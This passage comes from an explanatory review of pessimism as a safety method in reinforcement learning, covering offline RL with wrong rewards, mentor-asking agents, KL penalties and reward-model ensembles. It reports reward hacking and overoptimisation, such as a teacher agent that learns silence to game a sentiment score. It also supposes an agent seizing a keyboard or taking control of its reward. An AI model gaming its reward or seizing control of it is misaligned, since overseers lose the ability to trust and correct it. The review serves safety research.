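| Hopper, random actions | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker, expert | 107 | 108 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |
| Hopper, diverse | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
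| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

The labels matter little in the first four rows. A run ends when the hopper or the two-legged walker falls, so longer runs in the random and medium data are better. The expert datasets work because they contain little except good behaviour.

The "diverse" hopper data come from many policies of different quality, so an agent can behave in many ways and still stay within the data. With negated rewards, ATAC scores less than half of what it does with true rewards, but it loses little stability, keeping the robot up for about 910 of 1,000 steps.

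The half-cheetah never ends a run early, so all its recordings are 1,000 steps long and their length doesn't indicate their quality. On the medium data, wrong reward labels give about the same result as behaviour cloning. On the mixture of medium and expert data, they do much worse, because the log contains both good and bad running and the agent needs the reward to tell them apart. Broader data can therefore raise the best result an agent could reach with the right reward, but also make a wrong reward more damaging. This goes against the common advice to collect the most varied data possible.

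CQL was far less robust. On the medium walker data, it scored 81 with true rewards but 1 to 15 with wrong ones, and the robot fell sooner than in the recordings. The wrong rewards may not be the main cause. Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls in all the wrong-reward runs for the hopper and walker, and with those falls deleted, CQL scored just 2 even with true rewards. On the expert walker data, CQL scored 108 whether the rewards were true or wrong. IQL generally came between CQL and ATAC.

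Another algorithm, the decision transformer, scored 62 to 64 on the medium hopper data under all four kinds of label. It learns to predict recorded actions and does not explicitly maximise reward. An agent can therefore be insensitive to wrong labels without being pessimistic. The better evidence for the theory is that ATAC did much better than both behaviour cloning and the average recorded run on the logs where the theory predicts it should.

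To get these results, Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of wrong label, and chose the setting that scored best by the *true* reward. On the medium hopper data, ATAC's setting was 100 for zero and random labels but 1 for negated ones. A designer who does not know the true reward could not tune an agent this way. The tuning runs could also overstate performance. PSPI, a related algorithm, scored 101 in the tuning runs on one hopper dataset with random labels, but averaged only 59 over ten new runs with the same setting.

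### Reaching a goal with the wrong reward

In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm has to press a button, open a door or insert a peg, and a good policy finishes quickly. Li and colleagues recorded 110 runs per task, most of them from a scripted policy with random noise added, and tested the agents on goals absent from the data. On peg insertion, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones. When picking objects from a bin, behaviour cloning succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC 37% to 49%, depending on the reward.

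ATAC can learn to succeed even with random or negated labels. This is surprising at first, because these labels give zero or more reward at every step, so long failed runs collect the most labelled reward. ATAC can still succeed because Li and colleagues marked success as a lasting end state and cut off failed runs after 500 steps, which leads a pessimistic agent to treat the future as safe after success but unknown after failure. In the original version of these tasks, every run lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally have no positive bias. The bias that helped the agents therefore came partly from how Li and colleagues chose to end the runs.

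They recommend that researchers train agents on wrong rewards as a routine check. Their suggested estimate of a dataset's positive bias is

best possible score ÷ (best possible score − lowest score under the three wrong rewards).

If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah data. A high estimate is a warning that an algorithm can do well on the dataset without using the reward. The estimate is useful for benchmarks, but computing it requires scoring the agents by the true reward.

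### Removing the unsafe records

The theorem suggests that a designer could train a safe agent by finding and deleting the unsafe records in the log, without a special safety algorithm. If every remaining state is safe, and some safe policy can stay within the log, then a sufficiently pessimistic agent should visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward labels are.

Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every recorded step with a cost above zero and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. Choosing the best specialised safety algorithm for each task kept the cost within the limit on 7.

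That is a respectable result for such a simple method, but it falls well short of reliable safety. On two tasks where a simulated car drives in circles, both agents incurred five to six times the permitted cost. The specialised algorithms also exceeded the limit there, though by less. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and suspect that the circle data are hard to learn from. The test used only the true rewards, so it does not show that filtering keeps an agent safe when the reward is wrong.

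Filtering also does little when the harmful trips contain the same movements as the safe ones. The warehouse robot injured workers on 30 of its 200 trips down the main corridor. If the injuries happened only when it cut a certain corner, deleting those steps would remove that movement from the data support, and a pessimistic robot would learn to avoid it. But if the robot made the same movements on all 200 trips and a worker happened to be standing there on 30 of them, deleting those trips would leave the same movements in the other 170. The penalty for the corridor would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11, and the log would contain no sign of danger.

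### When the log favours the wrong behaviour

The same mechanism can work against the user. Suppose the grid world recordings had instead stopped at the key and continued after the lava. With a value of −10 for a missing future, the key route would score 1 − 10 = −9 and the lava route about −1, so a pessimistic agent would walk into the lava even though every reward label was correct. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user intends, the right reward will not produce the right behaviour.

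They apply the warning to social prejudice. If the decisions in a log treated people differently by race or gender, a pessimistic agent trained on it tends to reproduce the pattern. A designer can't easily correct this by relabelling the records with a fairer reward, because pessimism makes the agent less sensitive to good labels as well as bad ones.

On the other hand, they point out that an agent may be able to learn good behaviour without any examples of bad behaviour. For example, researchers would not have to harm patients to teach a medical system to avoid harm. But somebody has to make sure the log contains only acceptable behaviour, which may be as hard as writing a good reward.

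### Evidence from later work

Some later results fit this account, although most come from studies with other aims. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) presents PAINT, a method that learns to control blood glucose from patients' labels of what they prefer. The researchers reversed the preference in a growing share of the labels to imitate extreme mistakes by patients. Performance fell sharply only when all the labels were reversed. The researchers suggest that pessimism might explain this, citing Li and colleagues, but they did not test that explanation against others. They also note that the usual goals of treatment probably match those of the policy behind the training data, which would be a positive data bias. If so, the system might respond weakly to a patient's legitimate but unusual preference.

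*SR-Reward* (2025) builds a reward from demonstrations alone. The reward for a state-action pair depends on how often the demonstrators would visit it, and training lowers the reward for pairs far from the demonstrations. Offline agents learned competitive policies from this reward. According to the paper, it suits online learning less well, because an agent that explores may reach unfamiliar states where the reward is too high.

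The choice of reward labels still mattered for pessimistic agents in a harder task where mistakes can injure people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained cars to brake for pedestrians who may be hidden from view, using three algorithms and three ways of labelling the reward. Simple labels were sufficient in easy scenes, but the agents needed better ones in complex scenes. CQL was highly sensitive to how much of the view was blocked, and BPPO learned to drive aggressively, especially with one of the labelling methods.

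Choosing which states to label may reduce the number of reward labels a designer needs. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) splits an offline agent's loss into one part that depends on the data and another that depends on uncertainty about the reward. More labels can reduce only the second part. The ideal states to label are those the best policy would visit, and a selection rule based on this idea performed well with fewer labels than competing rules. Selecting labels this way is more cautious than trusting the data to make up for a wrong reward.

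### A pessimistic fallback for an agent that keeps learning

An agent that stays within its logged data never finds anything better than what that data supports. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, which lets an agent explore online with a pessimistic policy as a fallback. The designer gives the agent a reward, a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and a limit on the expected total cost of an episode. The designer also supplies a *prior policy*, trained beforehand in a simulator or on logged data, that keeps within the limit but may perform poorly.

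Before each action, SOOPER adds up

cost so far + a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and the prior policy then takes over.

Being pessimistic about cost means estimating it higher. SOOPER does this by adding a penalty to its estimate of further cost wherever its learned models of the environment disagree. If the cost so far plus this estimate is below the limit, the agent takes its action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes control. For example, if the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10, then, ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 12, but the prior policy takes over if the estimate is 17.

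The agent learns mostly inside the learned model. There, an episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely earn more by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so SOOPER combines pessimism about cost with optimism about exploration. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two tasks, the agent kept incurring high costs because it could not learn from its training when the prior policy would take over.

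With high probability, SOOPER provably keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit, provided that the prior policy is safe in every plausible version of the environment and the model's uncertainty estimates are sound. The rule for switching policies does not use the reward, so a wrong reward can make the agent useless, but under these assumptions it can't push the expected cost over the limit. The guarantee does depend on the cost signal being right. If the warehouse's cost signal omitted injuries, SOOPER would do nothing to prevent them.

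Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as its prior policy, which came from a simulator, and stayed within the cost limit throughout. They then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained offline on about ten minutes of real driving data, using MOPO with penalties on both reward and cost. The car again improved and stayed within the limit.

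In a simpler simulated task, a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. When the agent was more pessimistic, with a larger penalty for uncertainty, it kept to the limit more consistently but performed modestly worse. In another simulated task, SOOPER started from three prior policies with different degrees of caution and reached near-optimal performance within the limit from all three. A cautious starting policy did not hold the agent back permanently, because SOOPER kept collecting data and its uncertainty shrank.

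## Can pessimism make an agent ask for help instead of trying something new?

SOOPER protects only against harms that its cost signal covers, and in a complicated environment nobody can list every bad outcome in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no such list. It plans for the worst where it lacks knowledge, and at any step it can hand the decision to a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy that acts on its behalf. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run in full, but its definition shows how pessimism could lead an agent to ask for help.

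### How the agent decides

The agent has one long life with no resets, and it learns as it goes. It starts with a large set of *world-models*. Each is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow any action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each world-model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight. At every step it does the following:

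1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
2. For every policy, find the lowest expected reward in any of the kept models, and choose the policy for which this worst case is highest. That worst case is the agent's *pessimistic value*.
3. Draw one world-model at random according to the probabilities. Draw a *mentor-model*, a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, in the same way. Calculate how much the mentor would earn if both were true.
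4. Hand over to the mentor if that amount beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

The first half of this procedure is planning for the worst plausible world, as in offline RL. By itself, this would only make the agent stick to what it knows. The agent asks for help because it judges its own plan by the worst world it has kept but the mentor by a world drawn at random. In an unfamiliar situation, the kept worlds predict different outcomes and the worst prediction is bad, so the mentor tends to look better. As evidence accumulates, the predictions converge and the agent asks less.

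### A lift nobody has tried

Suppose the warehouse installs a new lift. The robot knows the main corridor well but has no record of anybody using the lift. For simplicity, the value of a route is the chance of delivering the next parcel by that route.

| World-model | Probability | Value of corridor | Value of lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift is reliable | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The lift often jams | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
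| The lift falls down the shaft | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 |

Averaged over the three models, the lift's expected reward is 0.755, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the lift. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.6 keeps only the most probable model and also takes the lift. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps two models and the lift's worst-case reward falls to 0.50, so the agent takes the corridor. With β = 0.97, it keeps all three models and the lift's worst-case reward is 0.

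The robot with β = 0.97 may still call the mentor. Suppose it considers the mentor equally likely to take either route. The mentor looks better only if the robot draws both "reliable" and "takes the lift", which has a probability of 0.35. The mentor's advantage is then 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, as in an example Cohen and Hutter give, the advantage exceeds the margin one time in ten, so the robot asks on 3.5% of its visits to the junction. If the corridor is closed and the lift is the only way out, the pessimistic value is 0 and the robot always asks.

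When the mentor does take the lift and the parcel arrives, the third model is ruled out. Each further delivery makes "reliable" more probable relative to "often jams". After five in a row, "reliable" has a probability of about 98%, which exceeds β on its own. The robot has now learned that the lift is safe without risking a ride, and it starts using the lift itself.

### What the theorems guarantee

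Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is eventually worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Both results hold for any β below 1. The proofs require that the agent's sets of hypotheses contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that every reward the agent receives is above some small positive number. Without this lower bound on rewards, a prediction of zero reward could come true, and the agent could go on asking forever.

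The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β, while an agent that only imitated the mentor would choose heads half the time.

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the robot driving off the edge of the dock. The probability that the agent, over its whole life, ever takes an action that makes E happen for the first time is at most

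(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the true world, and c is a constant that tends to be smaller for more complicated events. A designer can make this as small as desired by moving β towards 1. If the mentor would never cause E either, then E will probably never happen.

The proof relies on an imaginary twin of the true world that behaves identently until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. MOReL's HALT state has much the same effect. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the twin's probability stays at c times that of the true world. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin among its models. Any plan that begins by causing E therefore has a worst case of zero, and the agent either chooses something else or calls the mentor. The designer never has to describe E, because the agent's set of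 models already contains a twin for every event that is simple enough to compute.

The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, limiting the probability to 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that it would help if the mentor took all the actions for a period first, since the agent could then start acting with a much higher probability on the true world. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

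The theorem protects only against *unprecedented* events. If the mentor has ever struck a worker's foot, the theorem does not stop the agent from striking one too. It also covers only events that an action causes immediately. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, posting as michaelcohen on the AI Alignment Forum, 2020) explains how to extend the theorem to a delayed harm E by treating "taking an action that will probably cause E later" as an event that happens immediately. But this event may be much harder to compute than E, so the agent may need a richer set of models and a higher β to avoid it.

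The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable world, but this also makes the agent impossible to run. An agent with a smaller set of models has no such guarantee if the true world is not among them.

Cohen also offers an informal argument, which he expects to hold at values of β much lower than those required for the theorem to rule out a catastrophe. Suppose an advanced agent has two hypotheses about its reward: that it depends on how satisfied the operators are, or that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that takes the keyboard hypothesis seriously has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses gives this plan a low value, because seizing the keyboard would displease the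 operators. Cohen and Hutter treat this as motivation rather than proof. The argument assumes that the agent gives the operators' satisfaction enough probability to keep that hypothesis.

### Would such an agent ever act?

Any action ends in disaster in some imaginable world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent might do nothing or keep asking its mentor for help forever.

Cohen's post *Safety cases for Pessimism* discusses this problem for a more practical design. A program called the adversary learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model. Allowing the world-model to fit the record less accurately makes the agent more pessimistic, and with enough leeway the adversary can make the world-model predict disaster for every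 action.

Cohen's main reply is that a mentor supplies the missing evidence. Each time the mentor takes the corridor and nothing bad happens, world-models in which corridors are deadly fit the record less well, until the adversary can no longer use them. In the idealised agent, all the kept world-models eventually agree with the true world about what will follow from the agent's own behaviour. No finite record can rule out every strange world-model. Cohen's example is one in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A penalty for complicated world-models stops the adversary from using many of these, if the agent is not too pessimistic.

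Cohen also suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions. A designer with examples of true and false statements could make the agent pessimistic about whether it is lying and leave it neutral about ferries. If the training data always punish lies, the adversary can choose a world that punishes every lie, including lies no human would detect. The agent can try subtle new lies in that world and learn that none of them earn a reward. This approach is less reliable if graders missed even a few lies in the data and rewarded them. A world that punishes every lie then no longer fits the data perfectly, so the adversary needs more leeway to choose it.

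Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the practical version of the objection in a comment on Cohen's 2020 forum post. A β high enough to make everyone confident of safety might produce an agent that always defers, which would make it useless. Cohen had already conceded something close to this, writing that an agent with a safe β might never become much better than a human. The theorems rule out deferring forever, but they don't show how soon it ends, so an agent could satisfy them and still call its mentor at nearly every step for longer than anyone would be willing to use it. Cohen's last defence is that too much pessimism is at least a "graceful failure" instead of a catastrophic one, which is reasonable where a mentor is available and a pause does no harm.

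### Approximations and mentors

Running the agent would mean computing probabilities for a vast set of worlds and then planning in the worst of them. Cohen acknowledges that practical shortcuts might invalidate the safety results. In the doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) identifies efficient and accurate estimates of uncertainty as what is still missing. The thesis contributes a faster method for one family of statistical models, but this is far from a world-model for a general-purpose agent.

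The mentor also has to be safe, because the theorem allows E to happen if the mentor causes it. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to avoid dangerous sequences of actions, whereas a supervisor who watches an agent and intervenes has to recognise them in time. Avoiding them may be much easier if they are complicated and a person would never take them by accident. But this kind of agent tends to ask for help when its models disagree, which may also be when a human is least sure what to do.

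### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

A simpler way to keep an agent from doing what its mentor would never do is to make it stay close to a copy of the mentor. Developers of language models have widely used this approach. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a *KL penalty* for moving its output probabilities away from those of the original model. For a single choice, the KL divergence is

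the sum, over all actions a, of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where p is the agent's probability for the action and q is the reference policy's. The unit is the nat. If q(a) is zero, an agent that ever takes that action has an infinite divergence, so the penalty rules it out completely.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection largely disappears when the reference is a *learned imitator* of trusted people instead of the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator lacks the evidence to rule out behaviour the people would never show. It therefore has to give that behaviour some probability, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit.

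Suppose something unprecedented happens, and the imitator assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a human responding by taking control of the reward and keeping it. An agent that does this with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. It incurs this penalty only once. Given that the behaviour has begun, the imitator assigns a high probability to more of the same, so continuing adds almost no penalty.

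The general theorem uses the same construction as the proof about pessimism. For every hypothesis about how the humans behave, the imitator also has to consider an alternative in which they behave identically until some event E and pursue maximum reward afterwards. Data from before E can't be used to distinguish the two. In the proof about pessimism, the alternative hypothesis is about the world, and it makes causing E look disastrous to Cohen and Hutter's agent. The alternative hypothesis about humans instead makes reward-seeking after E look slightly plausible, and the agent exploits this. The divergence from the imitator needed to reach nearly maximal reward is limited by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal, the event and one further quantity. This limit does not depend on how safely the humans behaved.

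More training data hardly helps, because some fairly simple events will still be missing from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

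The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, and it is worrying only if the policies with nearly maximal reward are bad. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

### The teacher that said nothing

In the experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the teacher's reference policy. After each reply, a separate program scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

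Cohen and colleagues had trouble with an ordinary KL penalty. Once the agent found a good strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning. They instead capped the total KL divergence over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

The agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send empty replies back, which scored a neutral 0.5 and were so short that many fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. It used much of that budget in the first few messages, and staying silent after that used little more. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less reliably.

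A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the humans whose text the imitator had learned to predict.

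GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. When conversations were made longer without raising the budget, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Total divergence is therefore a better guide than divergence per token to how far training can derail a model.

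The experiment is evidence for part of the theory, since it shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern for a small one-time penalty. But the only harm was that the teacher was rude, and the experiment does not show that the best reward-seeking strategies are generally simple enough to keep the penalty small. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their base model and training were too weak to test the whole argument.

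### An imitator that asks

The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps several of the most probable hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. Suppose it keeps two hypotheses about how a human would leave the junction.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
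| Take the side corridor | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Take the lift | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to only 0.75, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.25. Disagreement about what a human would do therefore leads directly to a request for help.

If the true description of the humans is among the hypotheses the pessimistic imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans would. A KL budget measured against the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured against the humans, and the imitator gives zero probability to anything they would never do. It enforces "don't do anything I might never do", whereas an ordinary imitator enforces only "don't do anything you know I would never do". Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the probability of asking for help falls to zero over time.

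The agent also needs the option of not acting, because the imitator may sometimes give every action a probability of zero. Nobody has built such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

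An agent can ask for help at the right time without assigning a probability to every possible world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the world-models with a measure of distance between situations. The agent tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable mistake, about as well as its mentor does. It never observes how risky an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers.

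They first prove that this is impossible in general. Even with a perfectly safe mentor, any agent that asks for help at a rate that falls towards zero will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one region by asking in another. It must guess wherever it has not asked. Each wrong guess may be only slightly dangerous, but the risks build up. An agent that takes a 1-in-10,000 risk 100,000 times has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving all of them.

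The outlook is much better under two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, a mentor's answer in one situation carries over to similar ones, with a possible loss of safety that grows no faster than the distance between the situations. The agent then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action, and finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the present one, the agent asks the mentor.

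The learning algorithm limits how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the agent's *total* extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the planned running time grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The agent is cautious only in treating unfamiliar situations as a reason to ask, and it has no pessimistic values.

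A robot that never leaves its charger avoids catastrophe but accomplishes little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that essentially the same method also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor. They give the example of a choice between two unknown actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. An agent can't learn which is which without trying one, and it gets only one try, but a mentor who knows the answer solves this problem.

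Plaut and colleagues' guarantee accounts for early irreversible mistakes, which Cohen and Hutter's can miss. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. An agent that has already ruined its prospects can easily meet this standard, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues compare an agent and a mentor who both start from the beginning, so an early irreversible mistake counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

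The drawback is that the agent asks many questions. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1, about 530,000 when n is 10, and about 930,000 when n is 100. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question does eventually go to zero, but describing a situation would take far more than 100 numbers for a robot with a camera. Plaut and colleagues expect that a dataset of past behaviour could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation from scratch.

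They also assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they describe building one as a major open problem. Cohen and Hutter's approach requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, while this one requires a measure of similarity that places dangerously different situations far apart. For example, if the measure rates a wet floor and a dry one as nearly identical, an agent familiar with dry floors will not ask for help before driving across a wet one.

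The mentor also affects how good the agent can become. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. They cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which, for a finite set of hypotheses, the agent approaches the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

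### Asking when parts of a plan conflict

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes another trigger for caution, which is conflict between an AI's predictions about different parts of a plan. He considers a future general-purpose AI that builds plans out of familiar parts, as he believes the human brain does. A whole plan may be new, but the AI has learned to predict the reward for each part. Its predictions conflict when it expects high reward from one part and something very bad from another.

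Suppose a warehouse robot's plan has three parts: deliver an urgent parcel (+0.9), save time by using the lift (+0.8), and leave a fire door propped open (−0.7). The plan scores 0.9 if the robot judges it by its best part and 0.33 if it takes the average, so the plan looks attractive either way. Byrnes suggests scoring it by its worst part, −0.7, so that one bad part can be enough to rule out a plan. The robot would do nothing by default when every plan scores badly. Alternatively, the system could pause when it detects a conflict, so that its operators could examine both sides and decide which should prevail.

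This differs from pessimism about thin evidence, because the robot would veto propping the door open just as strongly if it had plenty of evidence that doing so is bad. It also would not veto a new plan made entirely of parts it likes, even if the combination is dangerous. The proposal also requires the system to already have good reactions to the parts. Byrnes calls it vague and incomplete, and notes that somebody would have to set a threshold that neither paralyses the system nor misses important conflicts.

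One commenter asked whether doing nothing is the best response when every option looks bad, and suggested that the system could instead gather information, talk to others and keep its options open. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be a bad one for AI. He defended freezing for systems that nobody trusts yet, because letting any negative reaction rule out an option seems easier than ensuring that no other motive ever outweighs that reaction.

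## Does pessimism stop language models from exploiting a learned reward?

Byrnes wants a system to be cautious when its reactions to parts of a plan conflict. Developers of language models can apply similar caution to the reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people or graders prefer, whose scores serve as the reward in further training. They can train several reward models and lower an answer's score when those models disagree about it. In Li and colleagues' experiments with wrong rewards, the labels were fixed in a log, whereas a language model keeps writing new answers during training and so can find the ones its reward model overrates.

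### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

To train a reward model, people or other models choose between two answers to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the scores r to fit those choices, on the assumption that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The comparisons cover a limited range of answers, so the scores of unusual answers are little better than guesses.

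The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model scores 199 answers in 200 correctly, but the other one is worthless and has some feature that earns it the top score. The chance that the program returns a worthless answer rises with N, from 0.5% at N = 1 to 8% at N = 16 and 92% at N = 512.

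Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed this decline on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they used a reward model to choose answers, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N, because it changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high score without the quality the score should measure. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. A KL penalty for moving away from a reference model slows this down. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward model, and that developers want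 the model to move away from the reference when the improvement is real.

### A lower bound from several reward models

Pessimism lowers the score itself where the reward model is unreliable. A single reward model gives no indication of when that is, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several and compared three ways of combining their scores:

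- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the designer chooses λ

Only the last two are pessimistic. With the mean, one badly mistaken model can still pull a poor answer's score up.

The reward models' scores need a common scale for their minimum to be meaningful. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model could add five points to the score of every answer to a prompt and fit the data equally well. The minimum would then reflect these arbitrary shifts. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

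For years, designers had little guidance on which rule to use or how to set λ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They start with a probability distribution p over the reward an answer might deserve. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

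lowest, over all Q, of ( average reward under Q + β · KL(Q‖p) ) = −β · ln( average of e^(−r/β) under p )

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose answer A has a mean score of 1.5 and a variance of 1, while answer B has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.16. With β = 0.5, A's pessimistic reward is 1.5 − 1 = 0.50 and B's is 1.0 − 0.16 = 0.84, so B wins despite its lower mean. With β = 2, the adversary is penalized more for each change, so the deductions shrink to 0.25 and 0.04, and A wins by 1.25 to 0.96.

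The general formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The Gaussian version is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it can be badly wrong when the scores are not Gaussian. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer 2 points and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance, treating the ten scores as the whole distribution, is 2.56.

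| β | General formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

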